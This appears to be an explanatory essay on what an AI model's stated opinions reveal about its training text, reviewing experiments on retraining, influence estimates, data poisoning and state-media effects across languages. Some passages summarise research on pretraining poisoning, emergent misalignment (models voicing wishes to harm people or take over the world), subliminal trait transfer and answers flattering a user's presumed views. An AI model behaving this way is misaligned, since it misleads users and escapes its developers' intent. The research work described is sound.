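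A straight line fitted to the model's agreement rates shows whether they match the proportions in its training text, which the correlation does not show. If they matched, the line would have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. Model A's line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 65%, which suggests a tendency to agree. Model B's line has a slope of 4.5, which suggests that it exaggerates differences in the text. Researchers can fit these lines with data they already have, as long as they weight the model's answers and the documents in the same way.

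The corpora show the same pattern. The Pile and RefinedWeb correlated at 0.93 or higher with both of Olmo 3's pretraining collections, but differed significantly from both in the strength of their stance on free markets and foreign policy. In the table of corpus balances, Dolma and OLMo 2's fine-tuning text rank the policies in a similar order, but support for environmental protection is 80% in one and 97% in the other. A model that reproduced either proportion would correlate highly with both corpora.

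## Changing the training text and measuring the effect

A correlation between a model's stances and its training text doesn't show that the text caused the stances, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. To test that, a researcher has to change the text, keep everything else the same and train again. In an invented example, one model trains on text in which 60% of the documents that take a side support road charges, and a second trains on text in which 40% do. If the first model agrees with road charges 70% of the time and the second 55% of the time, the 20-point difference in the text caused a 15-point difference in agreement. A general tendency to agree would raise both figures, so it can't explain the gap.

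The two versions must differ only in the opinion, because further training changes a model whatever the text contains. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.39 percentage points. But a copy trained on true versions of the same statements scored only 0.31 points higher, so nearly all the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

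The size of an effect also depends on how researchers measure it. After the false training, the eight models Tian and Rizoiu compared preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests. They then had a fixed program choose a capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers as clues. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with the truthfully trained copies. A direct question about road charges could likewise exaggerate how much new text had changed a model's advice.

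Researchers have four main options:

| Method | What changes | Cost | Resemblance to real pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Part of the pretraining text | A full training run for each version | Same process, usually with a much smaller model and less text |
| Continued pretraining | Text added to an existing base model | A small fraction of a full run | Same kind of text, but it all arrives at the end |
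| Fine-tuning | A few hundred to some tens of thousands of examples | Low enough for many repeats | Weak, since the examples are narrow and undiluted |
| Influence estimates | Nothing, since a calculation predicts the effect of a change | No retraining, but heavy computation | Can use the real model, but only approximately |

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the first method on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, so they trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They used 550 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of Llama 4's pretraining mixture. Fine-tuning costs far less. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on false claims. The 40,000 machine-written documents for each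 claim cost about $80 to generate.

### Matching text and influential text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a response from one of its OLMo models and finds long stretches of it that occur word for word in the training text. This is useful for tracing a quotation or an odd phrase, but not for words as common as "I agree". Even a long match shows only that the passage was in the training text. The model might have given the same answer without it, so estimating the passage's influence requires a different method.

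Influence methods estimate what would have happened if a document had counted for more or less in training. Let *f* be the model's log-odds of agreeing with road charges, *L*(*z*) the training penalty on document *z*, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the total penalty. Giving the document slightly more weight changes *f* at a rate of about

−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The last term gives the direction in which the document moves the model's weights. The middle term adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training text constrains those weights, and the first converts the movement into a change in agreement. A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would make the model agree more, even if the document shares no wording with the answer.

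No one can calculate *H* exactly for a model with billions of weights, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also describes small changes to a model that has finished learning. Adding up the scores of 10,000 documents to predict the effect of removing them all assumes that their effects are independent, which is often false. Influence estimates are therefore best used to choose which documents to remove in a real retraining experiment. Tice and colleagues suggest using their models for attribution research, since the models differ only in text that the researchers deliberately changed.

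### Further training on partisan news and Reddit

The standard early experiment on political text used continued pretraining. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used two models that were already old, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. RoBERTa fills gaps in text instead of continuing it. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums. Other researchers have since used the method with Chinese state media.

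Feng and colleagues then placed every copy on the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale. They tested RoBERTa by having it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and used a separate classifier to judge whether GPT-2's written replies agreed with the statement.

The copies generally moved towards the politics of their new text. RoBERTa shifted most strikingly after training on left-wing Reddit posts, from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social scale to 3.03 on the liberal side. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.61 on the economic one, while news moved it by 0.64 and 0.90. Training on more partisan text and making more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues took the small shifts as a sign that the political leaning a model gets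 from its original pretraining is hard to change.

Because the copies started from the same model, the added text caused the differences between them, but it is less clear which feature of the text was responsible. Left-wing and right-wing forums differ in topics, tone and vocabulary as well as in opinion. More of the Political Compass propositions lean right than left, so text that only made a model more likely to disagree would also move its score to the left.

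A second test makes it less likely that the shifts were only a quirk of the questionnaire, because it found small differences in a task that didn't require stating an opinion. After identical further training to detect hate speech, the copy that had trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 out of 100 on posts attacking Black people, and the copy that had trained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0. On posts attacking white people, the left-wing copy scored 86.2 and the right-wing copy scored 86.9.

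### Small amounts of text in pretraining

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from scratch instead. They mixed ordinary web text with a little text that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. For each pair, they then took 20 new statements favouring the same company and checked whether the model gave each one a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text gave the higher probability to the version favouring that company 51% to 57% of the time.

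The table gives the increase over those models, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest of the five model sizes. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used ordinary conversations with no planted text.

| Planted share of tokens | 65 million parameters, base | After SFT | 1.3 billion parameters, base | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
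| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the larger base model, a hundred times as much planted text had only 1.7 times the effect, and going from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing. The amount of planted text therefore can't be inferred from the strength of the preference. The larger model was more sensitive to the smallest share of planted text, but it had also trained on twenty times as much text, so it saw twenty times as much planted text at the same percentage. The results can't show whether the greater sensitivity came from the model's size or from the additional planted text.

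Fine-tuning removed most of the preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two or three percentage points left in the largest model amount to one or two of the 60 test statements, which could be chance.

Graf and colleagues also varied the format of the planted text: a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, a question and answer, or the same words with no labels. At the 0.1% share, all three raised the base models' preference by 17 to 21 points. But they tested each base model in the format of its own planted text, so this doesn't show that a preference carries over from one format to another. After fine-tuning, every model answered in the same chat format. In the largest model, an effect of 2.6 points remained for the conversation format and 2.2 points for the question format, but none remained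 for the unlabelled text.

These percentages are shares of all the text, not the corpus balance. Direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault are probably rare on the web, so even 0.001% of the tokens might have been most of the relevant text the model learned from. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tiny minority can outweigh a majority. To test that for road charges, researchers would have to count the existing texts on both sides before adding any.

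Tice and colleagues used larger models and studied a different subject, the behaviour of AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text with about 1% of added documents. For one of these two models, the added documents showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and for the other they showed AI systems behaving well. The models then chose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of short scenarios.

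| Pretraining text | Unsafe choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Unsafe choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Giving the models the same post-training changed this order. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now made fewer unsafe choices than the model trained on ordinary text, so the extra documents had opposite effects on the base model and the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Someone who saw only the two assistants would have guessed wrongly which had trained on more text about misbehaving AI.

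The timing of the text also mattered. After post-training, the model given documents about well-behaved AI throughout its training made unsafe choices 13.2% of the time. Another model, given about a tenth as many, all in the final 1% of its base training, made them 15.2% of the time. Researchers who count opinions in a corpus usually ignore when each document appeared, so they could miss a difference like this.

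### Text that reports a claim to reject it

An article that debunks a claim counts as opposition in the corpus balance, but it also repeats the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning stops a model from learning a claim. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented false claims as true, and in some runs they put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version described the document as synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts.

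The disclaimers weakened the model's agreement with only the most absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They made little or no difference to plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The model understood the warning, since it easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them. The only change that worked for every kind of claim was training on conversations in which the system prompt called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model didn't repeat the claims.

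Slocum and colleagues' documents gave one warning and then supported the claim at length, unlike a real rebuttal. Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment is closer to a real correction. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, and asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

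| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The corrections may have made the false claim slightly more common in the model's answers, but the difference between three answers and one could easily be due to chance. Among the runs on false posts, which differed only in their random seed, the count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12. A corrected post can also give the right facts without repeating the wrong ones, so the experiment did not test rebuttals alone.

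Many documents report a view without accepting or rejecting it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or being lovable. Llama 3.1 8B chose statements expressing the same belief 22.0 points more often after training on the reactions as its own replies. The increase was 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and still 11.2 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet.

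Attributing a view to someone else therefore weakened its effect by a quarter to a half. If policy opinions work the same way, an article that quotes supporters of road charges at length and dismisses them in one sentence could make a model more supportive of the charges, even though the article would be counted as opposed in the corpus balance. Researchers could test this by training one model on each of two sets of articles that reach the same conclusion but give different amounts of space to the view they reject.

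### Stances with no matching text

Wu and colleagues' models also acquired beliefs that their training text almost never stated. Words that named the belief occurred in at most 1.2% of the replies, and none of the test statements appeared in the training text. Yet in all ten models, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 17% by 14 to 24 percentage points. The training also affected unrelated tasks. For example, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer.

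Betley and colleagues (2025) had found a more alarming case, now known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. On unrelated questions, the model expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, while a copy trained on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

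Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 points on this test and by 23.1 on a test of deception. Only two of 12 open models showed the effect in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while the model kept at least 90% of its new coding skill. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that another study of open models, by Dickson, found a misalignment rate well under 1%.

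The flawed code is only part of the cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict models' scores after narrow fine-tuning from their internal activity beforehand. The fine-tuning text seems to have brought out associations formed in earlier training. Those associations must have come from somewhere in the earlier data, but they don't necessarily reflect most of it.

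Betley and colleagues' later paper, *Weird Generalization* (2025), used harmless material. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds with 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, notes that the effect was much weaker in open models. It also shows that an effect can grow when the examples that cause it become a smaller share of the training data. Clarke and colleagues linked 600 examples with old bird names to users called Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names and other users raised the rate of nineteenth-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9% in one model.

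Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed even the loose connection between old birds and old opinions. They called the result subliminal learning, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats.
2. Collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
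3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those requests and answers.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

The student can acquire the teacher's preference from lists that contain only numbers, but the effect depends heavily on the model. Clarke and colleagues used teachers instructed to answer only in German and trained students on up to 100,000 of the teachers' number lists. A small Gemma model then answered ordinary questions in German 74% of the time in one run, while a Qwen model did so at most 4% of the time.

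Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues later traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect. The student can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often became more likely to name a colour related to the teacher's favourite.

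Transfer may not always require a shared base model, a condition that would seem to rule out most real cases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a wide range of subjects. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of transfer with survey opinions. They used Llama models that favoured one group's answers to produce training material with no explicit opinion questions. Smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models trained on this material acquired the preferences.

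This matters for any count of opinions in the training text. Much of the synthetic text in Olmo 3's pretraining, for example, is mathematics and code, which a classifier for views on road charges would correctly mark as neutral. If the models that generated this text favoured road charges, some of that preference could still have reached Olmo 3. No one has shown that this happened.

### From a small training set to a whole corpus

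Effects this strong in fine-tuning may be much weaker in pretraining. A fine-tuning set can consist entirely of old bird names, and it is the last thing the model learns from. In pretraining, the same names are scattered among billions of other documents, often with clues to when the text was written. Large web collections very probably include Audubon's names, yet ordinary assistants don't answer as if it were 1838. A model that has seen both old and modern books can learn to associate the old names with old books.

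Pretraining experiments support part of this argument. Documents about well-behaved AI had more influence on Tice and colleagues' base models when the documents appeared late in pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models. Narrow fine-tuning could also overcome differences in pretraining, since it led to emergent misalignment in all four of Tice and colleagues' pretraining conditions, including the one with the best-behaved base model.

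But pretraining text can affect answers on matters it doesn't cover. The documents about well-behaved AI cut unsafe choices from 40% to 6% in scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents. Those scenarios were still about AI, so they were much closer to the training text than a nineteenth-century outlook is to bird names. A direct test would mix the bird names or number lists into the data for a pretraining run from scratch, at several concentrations, and compare the result with a run that used modern bird names or number lists from a teacher without the trait.

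These results weaken the inference from "the model agrees" to "most texts agree" for someone who has only an assistant's answer. In the earlier illustration, an assistant agreed with probability 0.8 if most texts agreed and 0.4 if they didn't, so one "I agree" raised the chance of majority support from 50% to 67%. Now suppose that in a quarter of assistants, the answer depends on something other than the balance of texts on the topic, such as a few late documents, a persona learned from other subjects or a teacher's preference. If half of those assistants agree, the two probabilities become 0.725 and 0.425, and the chance of majority support rises only to 63%. If these other causes decide the answer in half of all assistants, it rises only to 59%.

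We can't get the true fraction from these experiments. Most of the researchers chose unusual training sets to find out whether such effects were possible, so their results give little idea of how often the effects determine an ordinary assistant's view of road charges.

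## Testing a model whose training data are secret

Most people can't count the opinions in an assistant's training data, compare the assistant with its base model, or retrain it, because the company keeps the data and the base model secret. They can still question the assistant, search public text collections that probably overlap with its training data, and experiment on open models. All this evidence is indirect, so its strength depends on how many other explanations it rules out.

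The most thorough attempt so far examines the Chinese government's influence on ChatGPT and Claude. In *State media control influences large language models*, a *Nature* article from May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments that control their media already influence what commercial models say through the training data. They ran six studies and acknowledge that each result, taken alone, could have a more innocent explanation. On their companion site, they repeat three of the studies on newer models.

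### Official text in an open collection

The argument starts with text of known origin. The Chinese government sometimes gives newspapers a script to print. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They call all of these articles state-coordinated media.

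They couldn't search the data behind ChatGPT or Claude, so they searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection built from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using the formula

similarity = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

where **u** and **v** list how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. Two documents with 100 different sequences each would reach 0.2, the threshold for a match, if they shared 20 of them. Two annotators read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other put it at 95%.

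About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the search term. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. A source can therefore contribute to a much larger share of the documents on one political subject than of the whole collection.

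Only about 12% of the matching documents came from government or news websites known to the researchers. Many of the others were web pages mixing copied official passages with unrelated content, so counting documents by publisher misses most of this text. Counting this way, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media websites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another open collection.

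A match doesn't show that a document supports the government, because critics also quote official phrases. It also doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained a model on the document.

### Finishing official phrases

To connect this text to commercial models, Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could finish it. They selected 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words at temperature zero and compared its continuation with the real ending.

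They measured the difference by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. A distance below 0.4 counted as memorized, so a 20-character ending could contain up to seven errors. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, and completed the ordinary phrases no more often. With a stricter threshold of 0.2, the rate for official phrases fell by about half.

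Official language is formulaic, so the models might have succeeded only because each phrase had one likely ending. To check, the researchers looked up the ten-word openings in 9.5 million CulturaX documents and calculated the entropy of the endings they found,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of each ending. Entropy is zero when an opening always continues the same way, and it grows as the endings become more numerous and more evenly spread. It was zero for 44% of the ordinary phrases but for only 6% of the official ones. The official phrases should therefore have been harder to guess.

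Another test used random three-sentence passages from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models completed 37 different passages closely enough to count as memorized. Some of these are condolence messages from Xi Jinping after disasters abroad. The messages reuse the same phrases, so a model could have learned to complete one by training on others, which are also official text.

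These results are good evidence that official text is in the models' training data, which is the weakest of the five claims one might infer from a model's answers. The completion rate doesn't measure how much official text the data contain, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was especially likely to memorize. A model that completed none of them could still have trained on the articles, since models memorize only a small part of their training text.

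### Adding the articles to an open model

A model can train on official text without adopting its opinions. To find out whether such text can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of documents:

- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
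- a random sample of Chinese documents from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated text.

Every copy then received the same instruction tuning, mostly in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, the copy's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, it was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time.

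All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After 64,000 documents, for example, the copy trained on the CulturaX sample answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?" The copy trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It carried over most to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with Simplified Chinese, and less to English. The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

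As in other experiments with continued pretraining, the new text came last in training, when it probably had the most influence. The 6,400 articles contained at most 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for a language model. But Llama 2 had trained on so little Chinese that the articles may have supplied much of what it learned in Chinese about the country's politics. A commercial model trained on far more Chinese text might change less.

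### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from official Chinese text, and this affects their Chinese answers most, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable, without telling them which came from the Chinese prompt.

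On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is about chance. Chinese prompts therefore didn't make GPT-3.5 more positive in general.

With a language model as the judge, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States. These percentages measure how consistently the answers differ, not how much. A careful judge could pick the Chinese answer every time even if it were always only slightly more favourable than the English one.

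The researchers had written all these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with questions from real users. They took 822 messages from the Chinese part of WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model they tested was again more favourable when prompted in Chinese.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. In the replication on the companion site, newer models tended to be even more positive about China in Chinese, so the gap has not disappeared.

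DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, shows a limit of the method. It is overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, and a model like that has only a small gap between them, as *Cross-Model Audit*, a page on the companion site, points out. The page therefore compares models with one another, using the Bradley–Terry model. Each combination of model and language gets a strength *s*, and the probability that the judge finds *i* more favourable than *j* is

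*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A combination with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Among nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages. A closed model whose answers don't change with the language could therefore still have learned from one-sided text, or its developer could have trained it to take the same position in every language.

### From China to 37 countries

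China could be a special case, so the last of the six studies compared 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

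Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, language made little difference or answers in the national language were more critical. *Cross-National Audit*, the companion site's version of this study, reports the same relationship.

The pattern fits the theory, but these countries differ in more than press freedom. The six with the best ratings are Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania, while the six with the worst include India, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. Thirty-seven countries are too few to separate the effect of press freedom from the effects of wealth, region or the quality of the models' writing in each language.

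### Rival explanations for the language gap

A model asked a question in Chinese might guess that the user lives in China and supports the government, then answer to please them. The 52.8% result doesn't rule this out, because such flattery wouldn't change the model's answers about other subjects. The comparison of 37 countries is a better control, because models that simply praised the user's country would do so in Norwegian and Finnish too. But a model might also have learned that Norwegians expect criticism of their government.

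A smaller test on vaccination makes it less likely that models routinely infer the user's country and adapt to it. Waight and colleagues asked models in the main languages of 59 countries how old children should be for each vaccine dose. They looked at doses for which the national schedule differs from the American one. GPT-4o gave the national age about 8% of the time for countries home to 60% of their language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for countries home to 98%. The models most often gave the American age, whatever the language. This isn't conclusive, because the models may not have learned the national schedules.

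None of the six studies varied the user's stated identity separately from the language. A direct test would add "I live in Shanghai" to the English questions and "I live in Taipei" to the Chinese ones. The model's inference about the user would explain the gap if the answers depended on the city, but training text would become the more likely explanation if they still depended on the language.

Post-training could also differ between languages. Companies may have collected more examples of balanced political answers in English than in Chinese, or used judges with different views. The Llama experiment controls for this because every copy received identical post-training, so only the added text can explain their differences. When the researchers translated the instruction-tuning examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted articles became weaker. Post-training in a language can therefore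 hide some of what a model learned from pretraining text in that language. For ChatGPT and Claude, the size of the gap may depend as much on the amount of post-training in Chinese as on the amount of official text in their training data.

Post-training alone could also have created the gap, but it would explain the comparison of 37 countries only if both OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to be more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Neither company has an obvious reason to do that deliberately, although it could happen by accident if they hired people in each country to judge the models' answers.

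The third possibility is that ordinary writers tend to favour their own country, with no help from the state. The Llama experiment suggests that this is partly true, since even the CulturaX sample without state-coordinated text made the model more favourable to China. Scripted articles had a larger effect than either this sample or unscripted news on similar topics, so ordinary Chinese text doesn't explain everything. Chinese censors also remove criticism from the web before anyone collects it, so even the ordinary text is subject to state influence. Because the experiment compares this text with text under heavier state influence, it probably underestimates the state's total influence.

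Text in Traditional Chinese, much of it from Taiwan and Hong Kong, would be a useful comparison. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, asked two models 1,200 questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. If a commercial model were favourable to China's government only in Simplified Chinese, that would count against the idea that Chinese text in general is responsible. The test would be imperfect because what a model learns in one script carries over to the other.

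The gap could also arise because English text is unusually hostile to certain governments. Waight and colleagues checked this by using Spanish and Chinese in place of English as the reference language for the 37 countries. The pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese as the reference.

The combined evidence makes it likely that official text contributes to the more favourable answers in Chinese. It doesn't show that most Chinese training text supports the government, or that any model agrees with the government at the same rate as its training text. It also doesn't show how much the gap would shrink if the companies retrained their models without the official text.

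### The people who speak a language and the media that use it

The results of an earlier study seem to conflict with this. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) compared a language model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in many countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably make the model's answers most similar to those of that language's speakers.

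The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of Americans and 85% of people in China say they trust their own government. A model expresses trust in China's government in 40% of its English answers and 55% of its Chinese answers. The *Nature* article's method would show a clear effect of language, while the method of Durmus and colleagues would show that the model still resembles Americans more than people in China.

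Official media are also a poor guide to what the public thinks. A model that learned from them could move towards the government's position while moving away from residents' survey answers. The surveys also covered many subjects, most of which no government scripts. Huang, Lu and Cai's finding that models judged moral stories similarly across languages fits this explanation, since states have little reason to coordinate what people write about everyday morality. A gap between languages is therefore most likely on subjects where one organization supplies much of the text in one of the languages.

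### State media on the web and in search results

How often that condition holds depends on the language. In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues collected 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries. Their definition of "state media" includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as government-controlled outlets. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 1.0% of the Russian ones. Government-controlled outlets published 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2.

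In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. Much of the recent shift happened because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web text, while most controlled outlets did not. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classifications to every year, and these count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 classifications, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

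State media can also affect a model's answer without having been in its training data, if the model searches for sources before it replies. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about disputed territories such as Crimea, asked in the languages of the countries involved. They let four older models, including GPT-4o, retrieve articles from the state media collection. In one condition, a model could retrieve articles only from the country whose language the question used, such as articles from Russian outlets for a question in Russian.

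The models' answers shifted towards that country's claims. Answers in different languages also diverged, most of all when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. When the models could retrieve articles from every country involved in a dispute, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed least often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy.

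This experiment produced the kind of gap between languages that Waight and colleagues attribute to training data, even though the models' training did not change. Researchers therefore have to turn search off before using a language gap as evidence about training.

### Diagnosing one "I agree"

Suppose a closed assistant says "I agree" when a user asks whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. Someone who wants to know what this shows about its training data could test it as follows:

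1. Send the question through the API with no system prompt, no saved memory and search turned off.
2. Write ten versions of it, five that propose road charges and five that propose letting drivers in free, and sample 20 answers to each.
3. Repeat this with a user who supports road charges and with one who opposes them.
4. Do all of it again in a second language. Swedish is a good choice because Stockholm already has a congestion charge.
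5. Calculate support from both directions of the question, so that a habit of saying yes cancels out, and count neutral answers separately.

The table gives invented results for three models. Each figure is the percentage of answers that support road charges, among those that take a side. About a tenth of the answers are neutral in each case.

| Condition | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
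| English, user gives no view | 55% | 84% | 58% |
| English, user in favour | 90% | 88% | 64% |
| English, user against | 18% | 79% | 51% |
| Swedish, user gives no view | 52% | 82% | 87% |
| Swedish, user in favour | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| Swedish, user against | 20% | 78% | 82% |

Each condition has 200 answers, but if answers to the same wording are as alike as in the Gemini audit described earlier (*ρ* = 0.171), the 200 are equivalent to about 47 independent answers. Two conditions would then have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

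Model 1 follows the user's cue. Without one, its answers are close to evenly split in both languages. The most the tester can conclude is that the model has no clear default stance on road charges, and that the original "I agree" probably came from something in that conversation or from the app's instructions. The tester could find out which by asking the app the neutral question. The original "I agree" is almost no evidence about which side most of the training text took.

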